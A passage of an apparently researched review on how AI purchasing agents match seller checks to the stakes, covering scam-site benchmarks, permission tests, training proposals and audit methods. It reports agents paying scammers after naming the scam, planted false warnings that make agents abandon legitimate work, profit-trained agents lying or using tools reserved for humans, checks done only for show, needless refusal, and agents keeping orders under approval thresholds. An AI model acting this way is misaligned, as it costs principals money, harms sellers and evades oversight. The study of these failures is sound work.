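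Most agents that voiced a concern and still went ahead cited the user's request as their reason. Some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. That is worrying for principals who set a limit to cap their losses, because an agent may take a $12,000 limit as permission to spend the money on whatever terms the seller demands. Agents that stopped often said the same kind of request didn't cover the site's terms.

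Wu and colleagues separately asked the models to look around the same sites and say whether each was legitimate or a scam. The models identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them. This shows that most of the failures weren't due to an inability to spot a scam. It doesn't prove that the models had recognised the scams while shopping, because the instructions for the two tasks were different.

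The agents rarely gathered more evidence, whether they were deceived or stopped and warned the user. Only 13 of the 492 deceived agents and 88 of the 1,700 that warned the user opened a page with terms, reviews, contact details or company information. More than half of those 1,700 stopped without navigating anywhere, and 817 stopped before any of the decisive evidence was on the screen. A low deception rate can therefore come from agents judging the page correctly at first sight, without any vetting.

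There were exceptions. One agent, asked to buy an online course, read the fine print and opened the terms it referred to. The agent found a hidden subscription of $29 a month and stopped before paying.

In a further test, Wu and colleagues told Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash that they could consult other websites, including a search engine and a few services that verify sites. Neither model did so in any of 100 episodes. With the error rates assumed earlier, a search costing less than a cent would easily have been worth it before a $200 deposit.

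### A warning works better than a reason

The check rule implies that an agent should be more careful when it can't recover a payment. Wu and colleagues ran a test close to this by telling three models that their payments were real and irreversible. Deception fell by one percentage point. With the added statement, 77 episodes changed from deception to a warning to the user, but 61 changed from a warning to deception. The models may already have been treating the payments as real, in which case the statement added no information.

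The same three models were deceived much less often when given a one-sentence warning that some websites may be scams and that they should check before paying or sharing details. The deception rate fell by 24 percentage points overall, and from 34% to 2% on tasks involving payments. On the investment site with the 8,000% return, a model given the warning stopped at its first step.

The one-sentence warning also lowered completion on legitimate sites by three points, from all 159 tasks to 154. Whether it is worth using depends on how common scams are. With the earlier values for the laptop order, cutting deception on payment tasks from 34% to 2% saves about $38 per order on average, and the abandoned honest deals cost about $37. If one seller in twenty is a cheat, the warning saves $192 and costs $36. Five abandoned tasks are too few for a reliable estimate, and an agent that stops and tells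 its principal may only delay the deal. Still, a permanent warning may lose some honest deals.

*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) compared the effects of warning words and the facts behind them. The agents had document tasks that they should have abandoned because of a litigation hold, an order to preserve material for a court case. One version stated the hold as an explicit risk warning, while the other described the same situation in plain facts.

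| Model | Stopped after an explicit warning | Stopped after plain facts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 14% |

There were only seven tasks, and only DeepSeek's difference is statistically significant. In a second setting, where agents wrote and published documents, the gap disappeared for DeepSeek and reversed for Gemini. The result is therefore more a reason for suspicion than a general finding. If it holds for purchases, an agent might stop when it sees the words "possible scam" but still pay a three-week-old shop that accepts only bank transfers.

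Attackers can also exploit agents' sensitivity to warning words. Xiao planted false warnings in text that agents would read while doing legitimate work, then added a general instruction to put caution first. Across 51 pairs of tasks, the added instruction raised the share that Gemini 3 Flash wrongly abandoned because of the false warning from 9.8% to 86.3%. The share rose from 21.6% to 64.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 27.5% to 41.2% for GPT-5.4. Without false warnings, Gemini completed 96% of the tasks with or without the caution instruction, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem. A laptop seller could use this weakness against a competitor by posting a fake fraud alert where buying agents will find it.

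Telling the agents to check the warning worked better. Xiao instructed them to compare any claimed risk with official records or the underlying document before stopping, and labelled how trustworthy each source was. On 15 document tasks with false warnings, completion rose from 13% under the caution-first instruction to 100% for Gemini, from 27% to 100% for DeepSeek, and from 33% to 73% for GPT-5.4. So these models can follow up a claim when told to and when the evidence is available. An agent looking at an unfamiliar shop has no labelled official record and would have to decide for itself which sources to believe.

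### Asking permission when a mistake would cost more

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests when models ask the user before acting. Its 156 short scenarios cover files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each gives an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse.

The relevant part is a set of 48 matched pairs, each with two versions meant to differ in only one feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the proposed action either moves a file to the trash or deletes it permanently. Twelve pairs vary the stakes, meaning how much harm a mistake would do, and twelve vary whether the user can undo the action. The other pairs vary whether the user requested the action or whether other people will see the result.

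Ten models judged every scenario five times. Pochampally then gave them 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, without showing them the proposed action. The middle columns of the table compare the two versions of a pair. They show the drop, in percentage points, in the share of trials in which a model chose to act.

| Model | Fall with higher stakes | Fall when irreversible | Asked when judging | Asked when using tools |
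|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.0 | 63.3 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.0 | 45.0 | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.0 | 16.7 | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53.3 | 16.7 | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.7 | 60.0 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7 | 46.7 | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7 | 26.7 | 23.4% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.0 | 63.3 | 24.6% | 14.6% |
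| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 15.0 | 36.7 | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.0 | 20.0 | 47.5% | 4.2% |

Nine of the ten models acted less often when the stakes were higher, which is the best evidence so far that stakes affect what models decide. The size of the effect is much less certain. Pochampally found that 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Excluding those pairs cut the effect of stakes on GPT-5.6 Sol from 41.7 to 12 points, but raised it to 76 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 100 for Claude Opus 4.8. All the stakes pairs also come from three groups of related scenarios.

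Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's score of zero is also ambiguous, because a model would score zero if it ignored the stakes or if it refused to act alone in both versions. The three computer science students who labelled the scenarios mostly thought the agent shouldn't act alone even in the low-stakes versions, so there was little room for a cautious model to become more cautious.

Flash-Lite agreed with the students' labels 73.4% of the time, more than any other model. Pochampally showed that such a score can mean little by writing a keyword rule that asks permission whenever certain risky words appear. The rule agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. A firm that picks a purchasing agent by its overall score on approved and rejected payments could end up with one that also scores well but rarely changes its decision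 within a pair.

The last two columns matter more for an agent that spends money. Every model asked less often when it had to do the task than when it judged a proposed action, and the two Gemini models that asked most when judging almost never asked when doing the task. The models could always ask. But the two settings used different formats, and models working with tools had to come up with the action themselves, so Pochampally can't tell what caused the drop. Either way, a model's answer to "should the agent ask before paying this invoice?" is weak evidence of whether it will ask when it handles the invoice itself.

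The models did much better with written rules. Pochampally gave GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 96 cases in which a policy stated when to act and when to ask. Their accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of case, was between 97.3% and 100%, and their few errors were unnecessary questions. Flash-Lite did almost as well as the others, despite scoring zero on the stakes pairs. A firm could therefore probably get most agents to follow a rule such as "ask before paying a new seller more than $1,000". The firm would still have to choose the amount and apply it to the total exposure.

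All of this concerns permission. A manager who has never heard of the shop can add little evidence about it. Answering the agent's questions can also take the manager longer than giving a quick yes. Of 227 questions that Pochampally followed up, 107 offered a choice, asked about timing, or combined a request for permission with a request for information.

### Price limits and unrated sellers

In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) ran a similar test on shopping alone. They started with a case where everything favoured buying, including a suitable product, full information and free returns, then changed one factor at a time. The price ranged from 12% to 90% of the user's limit on what the agent could spend without asking. This measures only how close a purchase comes to that limit, so a $40 order and a $12,000 order count the same if each is at 60% of its limit.

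One variation kept the normal price but made the seller new and unrated, which is a good reason to check. Gemini 3.1 Pro never bought from that seller, and two Gemini 2.5 models bought in about a quarter of cases. The models most inclined to buy did so in 93% to 100% of cases. Shimizu and colleagues also found that models committed to purchases even after reporting that product information was missing, much like the agents that described a scam and then paid.

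The agents could buy, ask, hold back or retrieve more information. The comparison with human judgments counts retrieving information as a decision not to buy, so an agent that chooses to look up the seller's history gets the same label as one that gives up on the purchase.

### Bets from $10 to $10 million

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of how the amount alone affects models' choices, in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. They asked models to choose between a sure sum and a gamble with equal chances of paying half or one and a half times its average value. The average value ranged from $10 to $10 million, and everything else stayed in proportion. They offered 41 different sure sums, 50 times each, and found the sum at which a model switched from the gamble to the sure sum.

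A model that simply compares averages would switch at the same proportion whatever the amount. Two older open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, came close to this, staying within 4% of the average throughout. The four newer models became more cautious as the sums grew:

| Model | Discount accepted for certainty at $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0% | About 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 5% | About 15% |
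| Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 10% | About 24% |

At the top of the range, Claude Sonnet 5 would take about $7.6 million for certain instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Mikaelson and colleagues don't know why the models become more cautious as the stakes grow. The models may have picked this up from safety training or from people, who tend to do the same when the stakes are real.

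Some models were also more careful with other people's winnings. In a version with abstract tokens, Claude Opus 5 accepted 1.1 fewer tokens in place of a gamble worth ten on average when it chose for a person than when it chose for itself. The difference was 1.8 tokens for Kimi K3, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no difference.

These results show that the amount alone can change what a model chooses. But the models know the odds and have nothing to investigate, so they can be cautious only by taking the sure sum. A purchasing agent would do the equivalent by turning down the laptop order, which means missing a good deal if the seller is honest. A principal who dislikes large losses should want the agent to check more before it decides whether to turn down the order. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent.

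### More reaction isn't always better judgment

Reacting strongly to the stakes can make decisions worse. In *ContextAdapt*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) tested 12 models on professional dilemmas in medicine, law, finance and national security. They wrote a low-stakes and a high-stakes version of each dilemma, both on the same side of the relevant professional rule, so that the right answer didn't change.

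Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi compared high-stakes and low-stakes versions of cases for 144 combinations of model, profession and value. Overall, the models followed the rule in 93.7% of high-stakes cases and 83.4% of low-stakes ones, but the gap exceeded 20 percentage points in 43 of the combinations. On honesty with patients, Llama 3.1 70B gave the appropriate answer in every high-stakes case but only 8.8% of low-stakes ones. On medical confidentiality, Gemma 3 27B kept the secret in 92.5% of low-stakes cases but only 30% of high-stakes ones, although the rule was to keep it in both.

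Both errors fit a tendency to disclose more as the consequences get worse, regardless of the rule. None of the scenarios involves an agent paying a seller, and several of the models are old or small. If purchasing agents behaved the same way, though, one might report a suspicious $12,000 invoice but not sixty suspicious invoices for $200 each.

Cautious language is even weaker evidence of checking. In *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, Cahyono and Subramanian (2025) found a pattern of internal activity in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that separated high-stakes questions from low-stakes ones. Strengthening the pattern made the model's answers more hesitant, but the caution could be irrelevant to the question. When asked whether to take a walk or stretch, the model advised the user to weigh the cost of a new laptop carefully.

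### A market with optional inspections

Simulated markets come closer to measuring checks because their agents can choose whether to check. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which 100 agents trade second-hand goods priced from $1 to $5,000. Before confirming a deal, a buyer's agent can look at the seller's profile, ask for photos and inspect the item at a meetup. It can't inspect an item that comes by post, but it can wait until the delivery date to confirm.

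Even under ordinary instructions, agents tried to confirm deals without an inspection or before the delivery date. Wang and colleagues then told some sellers' agents to exploit other traders. Both sides confirmed 33.4% of the deals these sellers agreed to despite a missing item or an overstated condition, up from 15.4%.

The benchmark counts a skipped inspection as a failure whether the item costs $5 or $5,000. Under the check rule, skipping one on a $5 phone case may be sensible. Wang and colleagues have released the interaction records, covering 357,608 calls to the models, which could be used to test whether agents look at more profiles, request more photos and inspect more often as the price rises. That test wouldn't isolate the effect of price, since a $2,000 camera differs from a phone case in other ways too.

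## How could an agent be trained to match its checks to the stakes?

A firm may want its purchasing agent to check the seller more closely before a $12,000 purchase than before a $40 one. It can put rules in the software around the model, give the model a written policy, or train the model until it habitually checks in proportion to the stakes. Someone has to work out the right checks in advance to write rules or a policy, whereas training requires thousands of practice deals whose outcomes the trainer knows.

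### Rules in the software

A rule enforced by software applies regardless of what the model has read or concluded. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes an agent that can't freely access its company's bank account. When it proposes to pay $50,000 to a new vendor, the software requires evidence about the payee and the destination account. It also requires approval from the manager who delegated the authority and, because the amount is above $25,000, from a second person.

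A sensible limit can do harm in an unusual case. *AllPath* (2026) presents a trading agent whose limits on transaction value never stop it from closing an option position, because a limit that trapped the owner in a position would itself be a hazard. A purchasing rule should likewise leave the agent free to cancel an order.

Rules also miss cases nobody foresaw. A rule that requires a credit report on new sellers above $1,000 doesn't apply when a supplier of five years sends a $900 invoice with a new account number. Zhang and colleagues point out that a permission to pay can stay formally valid after the trust behind it has broken down.

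Software can also calculate what a check is worth instead of always doing the same amount of checking. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built AMV-Guard, a program for agents that rely on stored information. It estimates the chance that a stored fact is wrong, then uses the value of information to decide whether to check it. In one of their examples, a sixty-day-old shipping address is good enough for sending printed documents but needs confirming before the agent ships something valuable.

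When Wang and colleagues changed only the size of the possible loss, AMV-Guard checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. It allowed no harmful actions in the high-loss cases, while a version that ignored the loss allowed them in 64.2%. In the medium-loss cases, the two versions did equally badly. AMV-Guard relies partly on a language model to list the facts behind an action. It allowed no harmful actions in the main test, but allowed them in 8% to 15% of cases with unfamiliar tools, unfamiliar data formats or loosely worded text.

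The same paper proves that a larger possible loss doesn't always call for more checking. If the possible loss grows while the cost of declining stays fixed, an imperfect check eventually becomes useless, because even a clean result wouldn't justify going ahead. Suppose a cable seller offers a $6 saving but wants access to the firm's bank account. With the earlier error rates and a 1% fraud rate, the agent should decline without checking once a cheat could take more than about $5,600. The laptop order is different because the gain from an honest deal grows with the stake.

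### Rules in writing

A written policy is easier to change than software, and a model can apply it to cases its author described only loosely. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a procurement agent that looks up the relevant rules and reasons about them before it acts. It sends a $45,000 order to a manager because the order is irreversible and above a $10,000 threshold. When a planted instruction leads it towards an unapproved supplier, it switches to an approved one.

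Models follow clear policies well, judging by the near-perfect scores Pochampally recorded, but they also follow clear policies that are wrong. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), a payment procedure still used a $50,000 limit after a newer policy had cut the threshold for professional services to $25,000. Any rule that must always hold should be built into the software, where planted text can't override it.

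### Teaching a model what a check costs

Training might help with cases that no rule covers. Calibrate-Then-Act and CaRT are the methods that fit the problem best, but neither trains an agent to vet counterparties.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) starts with a puzzle in which one of three boxes contains a prize. The model can guess, or it can look inside a box first, which shrinks the prize by a known factor. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, followed the best strategy in 94% of games when it was given the probability that each box held the prize and could reason before answering. That fell to 23% without the probabilities, and to 20% with the probabilities but without reasoning.

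A more realistic task required the model to answer a question from a data file without being given the file's format. The model could test one feature of the format, run its code or give an answer. Each test or run multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a factor of at most 1, and a wrong answer earned nothing. The factors varied from task to task. In Calibrate-Then-Act, a small separate program used the filename to estimate probabilities for the format and gave them to the model. The program's best guess was right about 67% of the time.

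Ding and colleagues trained the model on 1,400 tasks and ran the final test on 300. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward.

| Method | Tests per task | Code runs per task | Correct answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, no estimates | 2.67 | 1.42 | 95.8% | 0.229 |
| No training, with estimates | 2.51 | 1.41 | 94.5% | 0.240 |
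| Training without estimates | 2.13 | 1.39 | 99.7% | 0.259 |
| Training with estimates | 1.98 | 1.46 | 99.1% | 0.268 |

Training without estimates raised the reward, but the model learned to always run a test before its code, even when running the code carried a smaller penalty. With estimates, it skipped the test more often when the penalty for running code was small. Adding estimates raised the reward only slightly, from 0.259 to 0.268, and the improvement was statistically significant only where the penalty for running the code was no larger than for a test. When Ding and colleagues supplied confidently wrong estimates, the reward fell to 0.203, well below that of the model trained without any.

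Another experiment let the model choose whether to search when answering factual questions, without training it. With estimates of its own accuracy, the model earned a reward of 0.293, up from 0.283 without them. Always searching earned 0.213, and never searching earned 0.226.

The percentage penalty for checks in these tasks wouldn't suit purchases. If each check took 1% off the outcome of a deal, checking the laptop seller would cost 300 times as much as checking the cable seller, and the best amount of checking would be the same for both. If the agent then bought from a cheat, the check would even seem beneficial, because it would shrink the loss by 1%. A purchasing agent's training should instead subtract the cost of each check in dollars.

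### Teaching a model when it knows enough

In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decide when to stop gathering information. In their main task, a simulated doctor questions a simulated patient. After each answer, the model decides whether to continue or stop, and once it stops, another model makes the diagnosis. To measure how useful each answer was, the researchers had a model attempt the diagnosis 50 times at every point in the training conversations.

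They then looked for conversations in which one answer raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points. For each, they made a near-copy that replaced the final question with a less useful one, so that the success rate stayed below 30%. They trained the model to stop in the original and continue in the copy, and also trained it on GPT-4o's written explanations of each decision. Adding earlier points from the conversations brought the training set to about 4,780 examples, and the right choice in 80% of them was to continue.

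Liu and colleagues compared CaRT with the untrained model and with one trained on the same number of ordinary examples. They also compared each model with a rule that stopped after a fixed number of questions, set to match that model's average. CaRT beat its fixed rule by the widest margin, while the other two models did about as well as theirs. On skin conditions, which were not in the training data, CaRT still beat its fixed rule, though by a smaller margin, while the other two did worse than theirs. Ordinary training had taught the model to stop when the conversation got long, whatever the patient had said.

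Another test used 102 conversations, half of which contained the decisive answer. The untrained model chose correctly 56.7% of the time, and training on pairs without explanations raised this to 84.9%. Training on pairs with explanations raised it to only 66.3%, but the explanations made the model's stopping decisions less erratic during a conversation. CaRT also did better than the untrained model on competition mathematics while using less reasoning.

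The labels in CaRT depend only on the chance of a correct diagnosis. There is no penalty for asking more questions, and a mistake about a rash counts as much as one about a heart attack. The model therefore learns a single standard for when it has enough information, whereas a purchasing agent needs a stricter standard when the stakes are higher.

### Buyers trained against dishonest sellers

As of early December 2026, no published work appears to train an agent to choose among priced checks on sellers. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) comes closest. In its simulated market, twelve buyers and twelve sellers trade used cars over 50 rounds. One cheat controls several of the sellers and advertises poor cars as good ones. When a seller's rating falls below 0.3, the cheat replaces that name with a new one rated 0.8.

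Karten and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on this market and on a separate pricing task. They report that it beat every larger commercial model they tested on a combined score for market stability, honesty, welfare and profit. But a buyer in this market can only bid or pass and can't pay for an inspection, so it learns to judge the listing and rating it already has.

Other projects train shopping agents in different skills. *RealWorldShop* (2026) rewards an agent for recommending good products, keeping to the user's constraints, using the catalogue and tools well, and finishing the task. Its listed rewards don't include vetting the seller. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains a buyer to bargain. Against a seller who begged for a quick sale, training cut the share of deals over budget from 7.81% to 0.20%.

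### A proposed training market

The design below is an untested proposal. The agent would practise on simulated deals, and the simulator would record whether each seller is honest but hide this from the agent. Stakes would range from a fraction of a cent to more than $100,000, and some payments would be reversible. The agent could buy, refuse, ask for escrow or run checks, each with its own price, delay and error rates. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) already simulates misleading adverts, seller ratings and warranties, which this design could reuse.

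The reward would be the outcome of the deal minus the cost of checking. For the $12,000 laptop order with an irreversible payment, it would look like this:

| What the agent does | Reward if the seller is honest | Reward if the seller cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Buys without a check | $1,200 | −$12,000 |
| Buys after a $30 credit report | $1,170 | −$12,030 |
| Refuses without a check | $0 | $0 |
| Refuses after a $30 credit report | −$30 | −$30 |

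With 1% fraud, buying unchecked earns $1,068 on average. Running the report and refusing flagged sellers earns $1,086.60, assuming the report has the better error rates used earlier. Checking therefore earns $18.60 more per deal on average, but the result of a single deal varies by far more than that by chance. The agent would need to try each habit about 23,000 times before the difference between the averages reached two standard errors.

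In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a way to remove much of this noise. They trained models on visual puzzles that involve finding something hidden. At every step, their simulator calculates how likely each answer is given the evidence so far and uses those probabilities to score the model's next move, so a lucky guess earns no more than an unlucky one. Accuracy rose by an average of 17.1 percentage points across three models and three sets of tasks, while a standard method that rewarded only correct final answers lowered it by one point.

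Before training, when the evidence was insufficient and the models had listed several possible answers, they still picked one in 3% to 68% of cases, much like the shopping agents that described a scam and then paid. Training cut that to between 0.1% and 2.2%. In the proposed market, the simulator could similarly calculate the chance of fraud after each check and score the agent's next move by its expected value, so the $18.60 advantage would count in every deal.

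### Pairs that differ only in the amount

In real records, large orders often come with formal contracts, urgent emails and words such as "wire transfer". A model trained on those records might learn to check when it sees these cues. It would then fail to check a large order written in friendly language and waste checks on a cheap cable from an anxious seller. *Beyond Detection* (2026) raises a similar question about whether models that help people resist scams work out which claim they can't trust or just react to urgency and payment language.

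The proposed market should therefore include pairs of deals with the same seller, wording, evidence and payment terms, but different amounts. With the earlier values, a check that costs $1 is worth 16 cents on a $40 irreversible purchase and $48.60 on a $12,000 one, so the agent should skip it for the smaller purchase and run it for the larger. A model whose choice depends only on the wording will do the same in both cases and get one wrong.

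Other pairs should keep the right answer the same while something else changes. A calm message and an alarming one about the same facts call for the same checks, and so do one $12,000 invoice and sixty linked invoices for $200. The market should also include $12,000 deals where a check isn't worthwhile, for example because the seller accepts cards. Otherwise, the model may learn to check whenever the amount is large. CaRT's results suggest that pairs can stop a model from relying on a shortcut, but its pairs vary the evidence, so it's unclear whether pairs that vary the amount would work as well.

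### Rare fraud in training

With 1% fraud, 2,000 practice deals contain only about 20 cheats. A trainer may want to add more, but that changes when the agent should check. As calculated earlier, a $1 check is worth buying on deals above about $247 when 1% of sellers cheat, and above about $13 when 10% do. When half of them cheat, the agent should refuse every deal without checking, because even a seller that passes has a 9.5% chance of being a cheat, just over the 9.1% limit.

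A model that practises in a market where fraud is common learns to refuse. In a market with 1% fraud, it then turns away 99 honest sellers for every cheat and gives up an average of $1,068 on each laptop order. Agent Bazaar's training carries some of this risk, because it adds dishonest sellers as the buyer gets better at spotting them. The sites that Wu and colleagues rebuilt for ScamWorld would also be a poor training set, because 87% of them are scams, but they could serve as a final test.

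*Reweighting* lets the trainer include many cheats in the practice deals without distorting the averages. If half the practice deals involve cheats but only 1% of real ones do, the trainer gives each deal with a cheat a weight of 0.02 and each honest deal a weight of 1.98. The model trains on hundreds of different frauds, but together they influence training only as much as if 1% of practice deals involved cheats.

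The weights should be applied to the model's updates rather than to the reward. Ding and colleagues used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. In its standard form, GRPO divides the differences in reward by their spread, which would cancel any weight on the reward. The division could also hide the size of the loss from fraud. Buying beats refusing by $1,200 when every attempt faces the same honest seller, and refusing beats buying by $12,000 when every attempt faces the same fraudulent one. After the division, these differences look equally large, so the model learns to buy whenever the chance of fraud is below 50% instead of 9.1%. Leaving out the division avoids both problems.

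Reweighting prepares the model for only one fraud rate. The trainer can instead vary the rate across practice deals, state it in each deal, and draw sellers at that rate. The model can then learn to buy freely at 0.5%, check at 5% and refuse at 50%. The box puzzle in Calibrate-Then-Act is encouraging because knowing the probabilities made a large difference there. After training, the firm has to supply a reasonable rate for each market, because a wrong rate stated confidently could be worse than none.

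### What else could go wrong

If a trainer rewards checks directly, a model can earn reward by running searches and ignoring the results. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) calls such checking "ceremonial" and rates it only one step above no checking. *LocalAgent* (2026), which trains a model to decide when to use a verification tool, caps the extra reward for using the tool when the final answer is wrong. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains a model to judge other agents' work and penalises a wrong verdict more heavily if the model didn't investigate first.

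The proposed reward discourages checks done only for show because every check costs money. The agent would go back to making them if the trainer also rewarded it for sounding careful. When Sin and colleagues rewarded one model only for accurately stating which answers were still possible, it did no better than the untrained version on familiar puzzles and worse on new ones.

A reward can also leave out harm to other people. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) trained shopping agents with a reward based only on the product and its price. The agents learned to use tools that the documentation reserved for human analysts. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, trained a small model to maximise its own profit from bargaining. The model got better deals but became less honest. When they trained buyer and seller together,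 the two sides' total gains fell.

A purchasing agent trained on its principal's profit might lie to a seller to get information, or skip a check because a bank would bear most of any loss. The trainer could discourage skipped checks by subtracting the whole loss from the agent's reward, whoever bears it. The harm from lying is harder to measure in money, so the trainer would need to penalise lying separately.

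Another weakness is that Agent Bazaar trains its buyer against sellers played by a fixed copy of the original model, so the buyer may learn that model's habits instead of how to recognise fraud. More varied cheats would be cheap to produce. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) had ten ordinary models play a seller who offers a free item and asks for the delivery fee in advance. The simulated buyer paid in 61% of 1,200 conversations, and running both sides cost at most $18 in total. Only one of the four types of buyer stopped the scam, and the sellers could deceive that one too.

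The proposed market should therefore let dishonest sellers learn too, and some kinds of fraud should be kept out of training and used for a later test. The firm should still set a minimum rate of random checks in the software, where training can't remove it.

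## How could an auditor tell whether an agent does so?

An auditor can start with the firm's written policy and a log of the agent's purchases, and compare the two in five steps:

1. Add up linked orders, so that every purchase has an exposure as well as a stake.
2. Put a price on each check, including fees, model use and people's time.
3. Plot the cost of vetting against exposure, on a scale where each step means ten times as much money. Make a second plot against the stake.
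4. Draw the firm's policy on both plots.
5. Estimate how much the agent lost by checking too little and by checking too much.

If the agent follows the logarithmic rule, its spending on checks stays near zero for small amounts, then rises by about the same sum each time the amount grows tenfold. If spending is flat, it doesn't depend on the amount. If spending rises with the stake in each transaction but not with the total exposure to a seller, the seller can avoid the checks by splitting a large transaction into smaller ones.

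The fifth step can change the verdict. Suppose a quarter's log contains 1,000 cable orders of $40 and 20 laptop orders of $12,000, each from a different new seller and paid irreversibly. The agent ran a $1 check on every cable order but on only ten laptop orders, so it checked 99% of its purchases. With the earlier illustrative values, the check is worth 16 cents on a cable order and $48.60 on a laptop order. The agent therefore wasted about $838 by checking the cable orders and lost about $476 by skipping checks on ten laptop orders, so each skipped check cost about as much as 57 needless ones.

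The auditor should report these figures as a range because they depend heavily on the fraud rate. Random checks that the policy requires don't count as waste.

More checking doesn't always mean better decisions. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that agents set to a higher reasoning effort verified their work more often but didn't reliably do better. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), small models kept looking things up after judging five results useless, and stopped to answer on at most 3% of questions. An agent with this habit would look thorough on the auditor's plot, but a rule that forced the small models to stop raised their success.

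Asking an agent what it would do is a poor substitute for watching it, as DelegationBench suggested. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge, where they had to establish certain facts before acting. On one set of cases, three agents each judged at least 95% of proposed actions correctly, but handled at most 52% of the cases properly when they had to investigate and act themselves.

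The software around the model also affected the results. With one program, GLM-5.2 acted too early in 66% of the single-action cases and failed to act in 1%. With another, it acted too early in 29% and failed to act in 37%. An auditor should therefore test the whole agent as the firm runs it, and again after an update.

### The same offer at two amounts

An auditor can use matched pairs, like those proposed for training, to test whether the amount itself makes the agent check, which a log can't show. The auditor asks the agent to buy either one $40 cable or 300 of them for $12,000, from the same unfamiliar seller, with the same web page and payment terms. Each version runs in a fresh session, and the auditor counts the searches, calls and reports before payment.

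If the amount made no difference, the agent would spend more on checking the large order in about half of the pairs where its spending differed. The chance of it doing so in all of six such pairs would be only 1.6%.

This test can show that order size changes how much the agent checks, but not whether those checks would catch a cheat. The agent may also be reacting to the unusual quantity rather than the total price, so some pairs should keep the quantity at one and change the item's price. To find out whether the level of checking changes at the right amounts, the auditor can try orders on both sides of each tier boundary, such as $200 and $300.

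### One order in sixty pieces

The auditor next presents the $12,000 order as a single invoice, as sixty $200 invoices from one seller, and as sixty $200 invoices from five shops that share a bank account. The auditor records how much the agent pays before it first runs the required check. With a threshold of $247, the agent should check before paying the second invoice when the order is split.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) argues that approval thresholds and authority limits apply to the full sequence of steps, so a system can pass every individual check and still break the policy. An auditor who looked at each payment separately would miss this failure.

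The split-order test shows whether the agent adds up its exposure, but not whether it would connect shops that leave no common trace or whether anyone is splitting orders in practice. The auditor needs real records for that.

### Clusters below a threshold

If nobody is avoiding a $250 threshold, the number of orders should change smoothly as the amount passes $250. A cluster of orders at $245 and a gap at $255 suggest that somebody is avoiding it.

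The usual statistical test comes from a 2008 paper by McCrary. It estimates the density of amounts just below and just above the threshold, then checks whether the two differ by more than chance would produce. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) also describes a simpler test that suits small samples, which counts the cases on each side of the threshold within a narrow window. Suppose 20 orders fall between $240 and $260, and 16 are below the $250 threshold. If each order were equally likely to fall on either side, 16 or more would fall below it only 0.6% of the time.

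Shops also like prices such as $249.99, which would produce the same pattern without any evasion. *Discretion at the Margin* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) could separate the two explanations in Colombian public purchasing, where agencies may use faster, less competitive procedures below certain amounts. This was possible because those thresholds depend on the agency's budget and change every January with the minimum wage, while round numbers stay the same.

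They grouped purchases by value, in steps of 1% of the small-purchase threshold, and compared the count in each step with a smooth curve. They found 49,631 more purchases just below the threshold than the curve predicted, equal to 86% of all purchases within 5% below it. The excess disappeared when they used the previous year's threshold instead. It was also absent for consulting contracts, which follow the same procedure whatever their value.

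The manipulation seems to have been costly. Purchases kept just below the higher threshold for open tenders attracted 3.52 bidders on average, compared with 6.97 for those just above it. Later additions pushed 46.2% of the purchases kept below the threshold over it. So a cluster below a threshold doesn't prove splitting, because a buyer can also get under it by setting the first estimate too low.

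In Colombia, the buyers chose the estimates. A purchasing agent that needs approval for orders above $250 might likewise keep its orders at $245, so the auditor should ask who chose the amount. A firm can also copy the Colombian method by changing its threshold to a new, unusual figure every few months and checking whether the cluster of orders moves with it.

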